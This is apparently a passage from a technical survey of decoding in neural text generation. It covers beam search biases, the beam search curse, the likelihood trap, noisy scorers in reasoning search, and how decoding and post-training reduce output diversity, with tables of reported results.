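Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023), in *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, tested the account by giving beam search part of the estimate it lacks. Their lookahead beam search adds to each partial output's score the log-probability of its most probable continuation over the next d tokens. A depth of d = 0 is ordinary beam search, and an unlimited depth is exact search. As the depth rose to 3, outputs became more probable and their surprisals less even, but their lengths hardly changed. BLEU was highest at depth 2, although surprisals were less even there than in ordinary beam search.

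So neither search error nor unevenness predicts quality on its own, and Jinnai and colleagues propose that the best depth balances the two. They tested only the first 100 sentences of an English–French test set, because at width 20 a depth of 3 took about 1,000 seconds per sentence, compared with 8 for beam search.

In Holtzman and colleagues' experiments on open-ended generation, beam search produced text with more even surprisal than human writing. This bias toward evenness may help to explain why narrow beams produce good translations, but it does not show that beam search output has the statistics of human text.

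### A word-order bias from pruning

Pruning can also create biases that the model does not have. Papay and Klinger (2026), in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, found such a bias in methods that force an output to contain certain words.

A thorough method keeps a separate beam for every subset of the required words that an output might already contain. Five one-token words need 32 beams, and each further word doubles the number. Grid beam search saves computation by keeping one beam for each number of words used, from zero to five, so five words need only six beams. But an output that has used a common word then shares a beam with one that has used a rare word. The rare word usually lowers its output's probability more, so the search tends to drop the output containing it, even though that output's remaining words are easier to include.

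Suppose an output must contain the words a, b, c and d, listed from most to least common, and the most probable order is d, c, b, a. With a beam width of 3, the search keeps only three partial outputs that contain one of the required words, and these begin with a, b and c. It drops the one that begins with d, so it cannot find the most probable order.

Papay and Klinger tested this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 sets of five words at random from the 5,000 most frequent English words and had the model write a one-sentence story containing each set. A negative correlation in the table means common words came earlier. A lower average surprisal means the method found more probable stories.

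| Method | Correlation between word frequency and position | Average total surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| One beam per subset of words | 0.018 (not significant) | 58.40 |
| Grid beam search | −0.100 | 60.81 |
| Fair grid beam search | 0.027 (not significant) | 60.48 |

Papay and Klinger's correction, fair grid beam search, lowers each partial output's score by an estimate of how much the words it still has to include will reduce it. The estimate is based on how probable each word has been on average in the search so far. The search can make this estimate because the required words are known in advance, unlike in ordinary beam search. The estimate can be too large, and so is not admissible, because a word can be much more probable in a particular context than on average.

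The correction removed the order bias but closed only about a seventh of the surprisal gap between grid beam search and the thorough method. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from keeping fewer partial outputs. The thorough method took 46.6 seconds per story, compared with about 22 for each of the others.

The bias was larger in a more realistic test, where Llama 3.1 8B had to write sentences containing related words such as "run", in any inflected form. The correlation was −0.28 for grid beam search and −0.06 for the fair version, whose sentences were also more probable. Papay and Klinger did not run the thorough method here, so it is unclear whether the remaining −0.06 is a bias or the natural order of the words. They also did not name the required words in the prompt. In preliminary runs, doing so changed the words' average probabilities and made the fair version erratic.

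## Why higher probability does not reliably mean a better answer

If models always gave better outputs higher probabilities, a more thorough search would always give better results. Before neural networks, translation systems assembled their output from stored phrases and used beam widths of 100 to 500. In those systems, unlike in neural ones, a wider beam generally found a translation that was both more probable and better, although the gains shrank as the beam grew.

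### The beam search curse

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems for eight language pairs at many beam widths. For almost every pair, the BLEU score rose to a peak and then fell as the beam widened. The peak came at a width of 4 for Czech–English and about 30 for English–Romanian. With length normalisation, the peak came at a width between 30 and 50 for nearly all pairs, and the peak score was higher for five of the eight, but quality still dropped at larger widths. Koehn and Knowles found that quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

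Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) named the problem in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* and studied it in a Chinese–English system whose BLEU score began to fall beyond a beam width of 3. Like Murray and Chiang in the same year, they found that the cause was length bias, a preference for short translations. Older systems shared this bias but could stop only after translating the whole source sentence, while a neural system stops whenever it produces the end token.

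BLEU magnifies the effect by multiplying the score of a short translation by e^(1 − 1/r), where r is its length divided by the reference length. This removes 14% of the score at r = 0.87, the average for Yang and colleagues' system at beam width 5, and 28% at r = 0.75. The lower score partly reflects a worse translation, because one three-quarters as long as the reference has almost certainly left something out.

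Yang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the right length from the source sentence. They then scored each candidate by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, multiplied by BLEU's brevity penalty with the predicted length in place of the reference length. They also corrected their software's stopping rule, which was safe for plain probability but not for length normalisation. The table gives results on their test set, where plain beam search at width 5 scored 32.9.

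| Scoring method | BLEU, width about 15 | BLEU, width about 40 | Length relative to references, width about 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | 34.1 | 34.3 | 0.88 |
| Length normalisation, corrected stopping | 35.0 | 35.1 | 0.91 |
| Average probability with brevity penalty | 35.8 | 36.2 | 0.99 |

Once the outputs had the right length, a wider beam helped slightly instead of hurting. Yang and colleagues also dispute the explanation Ott and colleagues gave a few months earlier, that wide beams find copies of the source sentence. They argue that copies appear only in datasets of European languages, and that the Chinese–English system had the same decline. Copying is therefore one cause among several.

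### Unlikely openings with near-certain continuations

Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, looked for a pattern shared by short outputs and copies. They tested translation, news summarisation and image captioning. They scored summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, and the other two tasks with BLEU.

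| Task | Width 1 | Width 3 | Width 5 | Width 25 | Width 100 | Width 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| English–French translation | 40.2 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 40.5 | 38.6 | 35.0 |
| Summarisation | 33.6 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 | 33.2 |
| Image captioning | 29.7 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 29.8 |

The decline appears in every task, but its size varies. At width 250, both translation systems did much worse than greedy decoding, the summariser did slightly worse, and the captioning system had lost nearly all the improvement it showed at width 3.

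Cohen and Beck borrowed the term "search discrepancy" from combinatorial search. A discrepancy is a position where the output contains a token other than the most probable one. Its gap is the log-probability of the most probable token minus that of the chosen token. In one of their examples, a French output begins with *comment*, and the candidates for the next word have log-probabilities of −0.69 (*vas*), −0.92 (*est*) and −2.99 (*venu*). *Vas* has no gap, *est* has a gap of 0.23 and *venu* has a gap of 2.30.

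As the beam widened, the outputs contained more discrepancies near the start, with larger gaps. A small example shows why. Suppose an ordinary output has ten tokens with a probability of 0.45 each, for a total probability of 0.00034. Another output opens with a token of probability 0.001, followed by nine tokens of probability 0.95, for a total of 0.00063. The second output is almost twice as probable. If its first token ranks fiftieth, a beam of width 5 drops it immediately, while a beam of width 100 can keep it until its near-certain continuation makes it the more probable output.

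An unlikely first token can lead to a better translation. At width 5, 386 of the English–German translations began with a token other than the greedy choice. Of these, 200 scored better than the greedy translation, 169 scored worse and the rest scored the same. The additional early departures from the greedy choice at larger widths mostly made translations worse. The harmful departures tended to have a much larger gap in probability between the greedy choice and the chosen token than the helpful ones.

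Copies of the source sentence, empty outputs, and captions that repeat a training caption all fit this description. Earlier researchers had noticed the repeated captions in captioning systems with wide beams.

Cohen and Beck then limited the discrepancies that beam search could accept. One version rejects any token whose gap exceeds a threshold, and the other rejects any token that ranks too low among the continuations of its partial output. They tuned both limits on separate data, and both versions removed the decline at large widths. This result is modest by itself, because a threshold of zero would also remove the decline by making every width return the greedy output. The stronger evidence is that the harmful discrepancies are the large, early ones. Meister and colleagues later built their main penalty from the same gaps.

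This account describes which probable outputs are bad but does not explain why a model gives them so much probability. Two reasons, covered in earlier sections, are that the training data contain noise and that the model overestimates the chance of stopping. The account also fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that beam search often translates better because it fails to find the most probable output.

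### Human ratings against likelihood

BLEU and ROUGE compare an output with a few reference texts, so they can undervalue a good output that is worded differently. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) instead had people rate generated sentences and compared the ratings with the sentences' likelihood under the model. On average, ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, and the most probable sentences were surprisingly poor. The paper calls this the likelihood trap.

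A curve of this shape explains why mild and strong preferences for probability have such different effects. Avoiding improbable tokens moves a decoder along the rising part, while searching for the most probable output puts it on the falling part. Probability and quality can still be positively correlated overall, because most sentences lie before the turning point.

### Beam width across 124 languages

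Most early results on beam width come from a few well-resourced languages. Hirak and colleagues translated 997 English sentences into 124 languages with NLLB-200, using beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. They measured quality with chrF++, which counts the short character sequences a translation shares with the reference and is therefore better suited than BLEU to heavily inflected languages. Wider beams improved translations on average, but only about half of the languages benefited from a width of 7.

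Hirak and colleagues also translated from seven source languages into 52 of the target languages, for a total of 364 language pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much translation quality and average output probability rose when the beam width increased from 1 to 7. Probability rose for every pair. They then tried to predict both gains from properties of the languages, such as how much web text exists in the target language, how closely related the two languages are, and how often phrases in the target language put their main word last, as Japanese does.

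These properties explained 53% of the variation in the probability gains but only 9% of the variation in the quality gains. For target languages with less web text, a wider beam increased probability more but quality less. This may be because a model's probabilities are less reliable in languages it has seen little of, so finding more probable outputs helps less. A wider beam therefore does not necessarily improve quality in the languages where greedy decoding falls furthest short of the model's most probable output.

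Hirak and colleagues stopped at a beam width of 7 because of the earlier findings on wide beams, so their results do not show whether these systems suffer the steep decline that Koehn and Knowles found. The researchers also measured quality by character overlap, because the learned measures that agree better with human judgement are unreliable for languages with little data.

### The best of many noisy scores

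Beam search over reasoning steps can rank partial solutions by any score, so an experiment can change the score while keeping the search the same. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues did this in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* and derived a limit on how wide a search with an imperfect score should be.

In this search, the model samples k possible next steps, each about a paragraph long, for each of the k partial solutions in the beam. The search keeps the k highest-scoring of these n = k² candidates. At width 1, the model samples one step after another without selection.

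The analysis treats the score of candidate i as its true quality plus random noise:

Rᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

The noise is independent for each candidate and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. One candidate is right and has quality μ_c. The other n − 1 are wrong and all have the same lower quality μ_w. The quality gap is Δ = μ_c − μ_w.

The highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. The chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among n − 1 wrong candidates, the expected number that do so is therefore about (n − 1) × e^(−t²/2). This number falls to 1 at t = √(2 log(n − 1)), where log is the natural logarithm. The best wrong candidate therefore has a score of about

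μ_w + σ√(2 log(n − 1))

The right candidate gets no such boost, because there is only one of it and its average score is μ_c. It outscores the best wrong candidate, comparing the two averages, only if

Δ > σ√(2 log(n − 1))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit depends only on the ratio of the quality gap to the noise and grows very quickly with that ratio. Since n = k², the largest useful beam width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

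| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

If these assumptions hold, a better scorer helps far more than a wider beam. Raising Δ/σ from 2 to 3 makes the useful pool about eleven times as large.

The simple formula overstates the boost for small pools. With 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.33σ, while the exact average of the highest of 15 normal draws is 1.74σ. Dalal and colleagues also give a more precise version, which yields 1.77σ. They regard the limit as conservative for two other reasons: a real pool may contain several right candidates, and the search loses the right one only if at least k wrong candidates outscore it.

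A more serious problem is that the limit compares average scores, so it doesn't show whether search does better than no search. Suppose Δ = σ and the pool has 16 candidates, far above the limit of 2.6. The right candidate then has the top score about 26% of the time, while a candidate picked at random would be right about 6% of the time. The right candidate has the highest average score and the same noise as the others, so it is always the most likely to have the top score. In this model, choosing by score is therefore never worse than choosing at random, however large the pool.

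Search can reduce accuracy only if the assumptions fail. The most likely cause is a scorer that systematically scores certain wrong steps above correct ones, since a larger pool is more likely to contain such a step. Perplexity could easily have this bias, because a stock phrase or a restatement of the question is very predictable but does nothing to solve the problem.

### Perplexity and a trained scorer on the same search

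Dalal and colleagues ran the search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One scorer was the model's own perplexity over the whole text so far, where lower is better. The other was a process reward model, which is trained to estimate the probability that a reasoning step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

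| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

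With perplexity as the score, widening the beam from 1 to 4 changed accuracy by between −5.4 and +0.1 points. With the trained scorer, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points, and the weakest model gained the most. The models and the search were the same, so the difference comes from the scoring method.

The accuracy drops under perplexity are less certain than the gains under the trained scorer. Llama's accuracy at width 4 has a standard error of 3.4 points, so its 5.4-point drop could be partly due to chance. Perplexity clearly did not improve accuracy at any width.

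On one biology question, a search with Mistral and a width of 4 narrowly chose a path that led to the wrong answer, C, over one that led to the right answer, A. Their scores were −3.0405 and −3.0496. In high-school biology, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 such selections. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these margins before widening a search, since this needs no answer key. A small margin is only a rough warning, because the top two candidates may be two wordings of the same step. They also suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions with known answers, which measures accuracy directly.

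They also looked at 25 questions that the model answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4. The wrong solutions consistently had lower perplexity than the right ones, so on these questions lower perplexity did not mean a better solution. This does not prove that noise misled the search, because a search that selects for low perplexity will usually end with a low-perplexity solution.

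The experiment tests the scorers more than the formula. Nobody can observe Δ and σ directly, and Dalal and colleagues inferred the useful widths from the accuracy results instead of predicting them in advance. They also stopped at width 4, where a single subject took about a week on one graphics processor. The trained scorer performed best at that width, so the experiment never reached the width where its gains should end according to the formula.

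### Probability and correctness at four levels

Zenn and Geiping asked more generally when a probable answer is also correct. They tested base and post-trained models (those trained further to follow instructions) from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with up to 8 billion parameters. The six benchmarks cover mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, medicine, programming and following instructions.

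They used eight decoding methods. Four change the next-token probabilities: low-temperature sampling and three methods that exclude improbable tokens. Two look for the mode (the most probable output): beam search, and drawing up to 32 outputs and keeping the most probable. The last two approximate the power distribution (described in a later section), which favours outputs that are probable as a whole.

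Zenn and Geiping first took one answer to each question in a benchmark and checked whether, across questions, answers with higher log-probability were more often right. For post-trained models they usually were, and the link was strongest in mathematics. The link depended on the benchmark and on whether the model was post-trained, but hardly at all on the decoding method. Results for base models were more mixed, and on the instruction-following test their more probable answers were usually worse.

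Part of the link between probability and correctness probably comes from the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a model's answers to an easy sum have a log-probability of about −4 and are right 90% of the time, while its answers to a hard proof have a log-probability of about −50 and are right 10% of the time. Probability then predicts correctness well across the two questions, but it could still be useless for choosing between two attempts at the proof.

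Averaging also makes the link between probability and quality look stronger than it is for single answers. Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers into ten groups by log-probability and correlated the group averages, which smooths out most of the scatter. A rank correlation on individual answers showed the same overall pattern, with less extreme values.

A decoder chooses only between answers to the same question, so Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and checked whether the more probable ones were right more often. On average they were not. The correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero on every benchmark except mathematics, where they tended to be positive. Sampling at such a low temperature removes most improbable answers, which leaves less variation in probability and makes a correlation harder to detect.

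The correlation tended to be higher for questions that the model usually got right, though with much overlap. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring these and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If the first answer is right, the model's accuracy on this question rises from 50% to 66%, but if the second is right, it falls from 30% to 24%. Zenn and Geiping prove that as a decoder favours probable outputs more strongly in this way, its accuracy on a question changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability among the answers to that question. If that covariance is negative as often as positive, a stronger preference for probable answers helps on some questions and hurts on others.

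Self-consistency is a popular method that samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. Giving the more probable solutions more weight in this vote often gave worse results than counting every solution equally.

Zenn and Geiping varied the settings within each decoding method, such as the temperature or the number of outputs drawn. Settings that favoured probability more strongly almost always produced more probable answers, but accuracy rose about as often as it fell. No method's accuracy moved in a consistent direction across models and benchmarks.

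Zenn and Geiping also compared each decoding method with low-temperature sampling. Many methods produced answers that were both more probable and more accurate on at least one benchmark, most often in mathematics. None reliably beat low-temperature sampling across all six benchmarks, even when each method used the setting that worked best for it in hindsight. The two methods based on the power distribution reliably found more probable answers, but these were not always more accurate. Methods that only leave out improbable tokens often produced answers that were less probable but more accurate.

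Beam search did worst in many of these comparisons, but this is weak evidence against looking for probable answers. Zenn and Geiping's software applied length normalisation, and its beam search produced much longer outputs than any other method, so their total probability was lower. When Zenn and Geiping compared average log-probability per token instead, many of the beam search results reversed, though there was no consistent pattern overall. They also tested beam widths only up to 3.

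The study also limited outputs to 3,072 tokens, and its main results exclude the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. With that mode on, the models often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. It is therefore unclear whether probability is a better guide among long chains of reasoning.

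## How decoded text differs from the data the model learned

A decoder that always found a good mode would still produce text unlike the training data. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any one sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, with a combined probability of 8%. About 97% of samples contain between 50 and 70 heads. The mode reflects the fact that heads is more common, but it contains no tails, which make up 40% of flips on average.

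### The typical set

Each head adds −0.511 to the log-probability of a sequence, and each tail adds −0.916. With 60% heads, the average is −0.673 per flip. The typical set contains the sequences whose average log-probability per flip is within a chosen margin of −0.673. For 100 flips and a margin of 0.041, these are the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. As the number of flips grows, the probability that a sample falls inside the typical set approaches 1, however small the margin. The mode, which is all heads, averages −0.511 per flip at every length, so it stays outside the typical set when the margin is small.

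This mathematics applies only loosely to text, because the words in a sentence depend on one another and most sentences are short. Eikema and Aziz still link it to their finding that a model's most probable translations can be very rare among its samples.

Ott and colleagues tested for this bias in a translation system. They picked ten words on the target side of the training data and replaced each occurrence at random with one of two new forms, at a fixed rate. Then they trained a model and counted the two forms in its output. Samples closely matched the training rate for every rate they tried, but beam search greatly overused the more common form. The source sentence gives no clue to which form is right, so the more common one is almost always the more probable choice.

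### Samples and beam outputs compared with the data

Eikema and Aziz tested whether the same holds for the ordinary statistics of text. They trained Transformer models to translate to and from English for German, Nepali and Sinhala. German had 5.9 million sentence pairs, while Nepali and Sinhala had very few. For each language pair, they held back 6,000 sentence pairs from the training data so that a change of subject matter could not explain any mismatch. They then compared the human references, ancestral samples and beam search outputs for these sentences.

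Eikema and Aziz fitted a Bayesian model to each kind of statistic to get an estimate for each group and its uncertainty. For length, the model treats each sentence's token count as a random draw around that sentence's own mean and estimates the group's average. For vocabulary, it estimates how closely a group's token counts follow the frequencies in the training data. Eikema and Aziz did the same for pairs of adjacent tokens and, to measure word order, for pairs that occur in the same order with or without other tokens between them.

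The samples were about as long as the references, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. On the other three statistics, the references usually matched the training data best, followed by the samples and then the beam search outputs. The samples sometimes matched less well than the references, so the models were imperfect, but beam search moved the text further from the data than the models' own errors had.

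Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, checked this on other languages, also with held-out training data. The table gives the average number of tokens per translation.

| Direction | References | Samples | Beam search, width 5, length-normalised | Beam search, width 5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish–Esperanto | 11.91 | 11.73 | 11.61 | 11.21 |
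| Azerbaijani–English | 15.54 | 15.15 | 14.45 | 13.62 |
| Belarusian–Russian | 8.41 | 8.29 | 8.23 | 8.20 |
| German–French | 20.19 | 19.99 | 19.62 | 19.08 |

Samples were 1% to 2.5% shorter than the references, and plain beam search outputs were 2.5% to 12% shorter. Length normalisation removed only part of the difference. The shift in length does not appear in every system. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020), Roberts, Liang and colleagues found that both samples and beam search outputs had about the same spread of lengths as the references.

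Statistics such as word counts can match the training data even when the distribution over whole sentences is wrong. Ott and colleagues were able to check that distribution directly for one English sentence, "(The President cut off the speaker)", which occurs almost 800 times in their French training data with 36 different translations. The model's probabilities for these translations matched their frequencies rather well. However, this check covers only one sentence, which the model had seen hundreds of times.

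Roberts and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a system's translations from human ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies recognised beam search outputs more than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but it could not recognise translations sampled from the system. A much larger neural classifier did better on both, though it was still less accurate on samples. The samples therefore differed from human translations in ways that do not show up in word frequencies.

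The close match between samples and data also depends on training without label smoothing, as Eikema and Aziz did, and Müller and Sennrich after them. By the formula in the section on length, a perfectly trained model with smoothing of 0.1 picks a token uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary 10% of the time. About 88% of its 20-token samples would contain at least one such token. In Roberts and colleagues' tests, samples from smoothed models were the easiest of all outputs to recognise as machine-made. Smoothing hardly affected beam search outputs, so a developer who looks only at those would not notice the damage to the samples.

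### How rare the beam search output is

Eikema and Aziz next drew 1,000 samples for each input and looked for the beam search output among them. They used both the held-out sentences and standard test sets. The Nepali and Sinhala test sets came from a different domain than the training data.

| Inputs | Probability covered by 1,000 samples, on average | Inputs where all 1,000 samples differed | Inputs where the beam search output was among the samples |
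|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data, all six directions | 16.4–57.8% | 3.3–37.0% | 54.3–92.2% |
| Test set, English and German | 6.9–9.1% | 41.5–46.7% | 44.3–49.3% |
| Test sets, Nepali and Sinhala | 0.2–0.9% | 52.1–87.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

The models in the last row spread probability over a great many translations. For most of these inputs, all 1,000 sampled translations were different. If the beam search output had the same probability for every such input, the rate at which it appeared in the samples would imply a probability between about one in 11,000 and one in 20,000. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the most probable translations account for so little of the total probability that the choice among them is nearly arbitrary.

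Empty outputs were rare too. With 1,000 samples per input, at least one was empty for 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out inputs and 2.8% to 33.3% of test inputs. Those inputs had 1.2 empty samples on average, so at most about one sample in 2,500 was empty overall. This is consistent with the exact searches described earlier, which found that the mode was empty for about half of the sentences in one test set, because even the most probable output can be that rare.

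The beam search output can still be a good translation even though the model rarely samples it. Most samples are individually even less probable, just as any particular sequence of 100 flips with 60 heads is less probable than 100 heads when a coin is biased toward heads. On METEOR, a score that compares a translation with a reference and gives credit for synonyms, beam search averaged 29.4 on the held-out data and 28.6 on the test sets, while a single sample averaged 25.9 and 22.4. Müller and Sennrich found that sampling gave the most faithful word frequencies but the worst translations. Eikema and Aziz also tried choosing the sample most similar to the others (minimum Bayes risk decoding), which a later section describes.

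### Common words and pronouns

Ott and colleagues compared word frequencies in 300,000 French sentences from the training data with those in the model's translations. Sampled translations had roughly the same word frequencies as the reference translations, except for extremely rare words. Beam search with width 5 overused common words and underused rare ones. Koehn and Knowles had reported that neural systems underestimate rare words, and Ott and colleagues show that much of this comes from beam search. Müller and Sennrich found the same pattern in their systems.

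Beam search's preference for probable output also changes how often a translation mentions women. Roberts and colleagues compared beam search with sampling on German–English translation, using two systems that each had a BLEU score of 16.2. Sampling from the fully trained model produced the English pronoun "she" in 35% of the places where the reference had it, and "her" in 33%. Beam search produced them in 4% and 2%. It also replaced these words with male pronouns more often than sampling did, and never replaced a male pronoun with a female one.

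This comparison exaggerates the effect of beam search. Beam search improves BLEU so much that Roberts and colleagues stopped training the beam search system after a third of one pass through the data to match the scores. A model trained so briefly has had little chance to learn when to use "she", which probably explains some of the gap.

Their second test avoids this problem by changing only the decoding of a fully trained model. In German–English and French–English, male pronouns are more common in the training data, and both a lower temperature and beam search raised their share further. In English–German, beam search instead overused *sie*, which is more common than *er* ("he") because it can mean "she", "they" or "you". Decoding for high probability therefore favours whichever pronoun is more common in the data, so where the data under-represent women, the translations under-represent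 them further.

Punctuation also became rarer as the temperature fell, and a wider beam did little to bring it back. Beam search produces too many untranslated copies of the source sentence, but samples contained them at nearly the same rate as the training data.

### Smaller vocabularies in machine translation

In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) measured how much variety translation systems lose. They trained three kinds of system on about 1.5 million sentence pairs of European Parliament proceedings. Each system translated the source side of its own training data, so the researchers could compare its output directly with the text it had learned from. The table gives results for English–French.

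| Text | Share of text made up of the 1,000 most common words | Share made up of words outside the top 2,000 | Different words per 1,000 words of text | Uses of *présidente* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 79.8% | 13.6% | 3.02 | 1,490 |
| Phrase-based system | 81.8% | 11.7% | 1.79 | 496 |
| Recurrent network | 83.0% | 10.9% | 1.56 | 291 |
| Transformer | 82.0% | 11.8% | 2.07 | 617 |

All three systems used common words more often than the data did, and the Transformer used about a third fewer different words. The feminine *présidente* became much rarer, while the masculine *président* occurred about as often as in the data. The plural *présidentes*, which occurs eight times in the data, appeared once in the phrase-based output and never in the neural outputs. Vanmassenhove and colleagues point out that losing synonyms may be harmless or even useful, since consistent wording can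 suit a technical text. Losing inflected forms is worse, because the missing form may be the only grammatical one. *Lost in Translation* (2019), an earlier comparison of 12 systems, also found that common words became more common and many rare words vanished.

Neither study compared the translations with samples from the same models, so neither shows how much of the loss comes from decoding. Ott and colleagues' samples suggest that decoding accounts for most of the shift in ordinary words, and that the model itself loses some very rare words.

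### Decoding and further training in large language models

In large language models, decoded text may differ from the training data for a second reason. Developers train most of these models further to follow instructions, and often to give answers that people or other models prefer. This training can narrow the model's distribution before decoding begins.

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured how decoding affects three families of models with public training data. They took beginnings of three to five tokens from the data and compared the real continuations, two to four tokens long, with the models' own. Their measure uses how similar the text pairs are to one another and removes the variety that comes from the beginnings, which gives roughly the effective number of distinct continuations.

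| Text | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Ancestral sampling | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Top-p sampling | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

(Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability.) Ancestral sampling doesn't change the model's distribution, so the gap between the first two rows comes from the model and the rest of the loss comes from decoding. By this measure, decoding causes 66% of the loss under greedy decoding for OLMo, 76% for Pythia and 73% for GPT-Neo.

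The remaining loss of variety and Ott and colleagues' finding that translation models spread their probability too widely could both be true. Ott and colleagues compared several translations of the same sentence, while Wu and Farnia compared single short continuations of 20,000 different beginnings. A model could vary its wording too much for one input and still miss some of the variety across inputs.

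Further training changes the balance. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number between 1 and 30 and calculated the probability of every answer from the token probabilities, without sampling. The total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make all 30 numbers equally likely. It is 0 when they already are and 0.967 when the model always gives the same number.

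All 15 models moved further from equal probabilities after instruction tuning. The distance rose from 0.063 to 0.520 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.135 to 0.966 for Gemma-3-4B, which then put almost all of its probability on 17. Top-p sampling with a limit of 95% added a median of only 0.035 to the distance.

Greedy decoding always returns one number, so it gives a distance of 0.967 for any model. You cannot tell from its outputs alone how much of that distance comes from decoding. Decoding would account for nearly all of it in the original OLMo-2-7B but almost none in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B, because Gemma's distribution is already concentrated on one answer.

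Training on human preferences is not necessary for this narrowing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to draw from specified distributions and measured the same kind of distance from the target. Instruction tuning increased the average distance by 0.15 for a Llama model, 0.26 for a Mistral model and 0.34 for a Qwen model. Mistral's developers describe their tuning as supervised, meaning the model learned from example answers rather than human ratings. More training alone did not increase the distance. After training on trillions more tokens of ordinary data, the Qwen model had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

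Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, through each stage of its further training. At every stage they drew 16 outputs for each prompt, using a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling at 95%, and measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between those outputs. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

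| Version | Supervised training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training accounts for about a third of the loss of diversity in the Instruct version and very little in the Think version. The supervised stage caused more of the loss in both. The Think version's supervised examples were reasoning traces written by just two other models. Six other versions, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the original model, kept 93% of the diversity on average.

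Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. The trade-off was clearest in story writing. A model acting as judge preferred the fully trained versions' stories to the original's more than 97% of the time, but the 16 stories for each prompt were much more alike in meaning. Their wording became more varied over the same stages, so counting different words or phrases, as is often done in translation, would not have revealed the loss.

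Changing the decoder cannot easily restore what further training has removed. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 language models and found that suitable and unsuitable next tokens are mixed throughout the ranking. A higher temperature moves probability away from the few most probable tokens, but much of it goes to unsuitable ones. A cutoff that removes the unsuitable tokens also removes many suitable ones, and these losses compound over successive steps. If each step kept 90% of the suitable continuations, only 12% would remain after 20 steps.

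*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) found no systematic difference in style between temperatures 0 and 1. Models continued human texts from the first 500 words, and their continuations were compared with the real ones on grammatical features that distinguish, for example, narrative from informational writing. Models without instruction tuning were often closer to the human style. Some models had to be left out at temperature 0 in Czech because they repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely. In English, GPT-3.5 Turbo depended heavily on temperature. In a mode that simply continues a text, it did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0.

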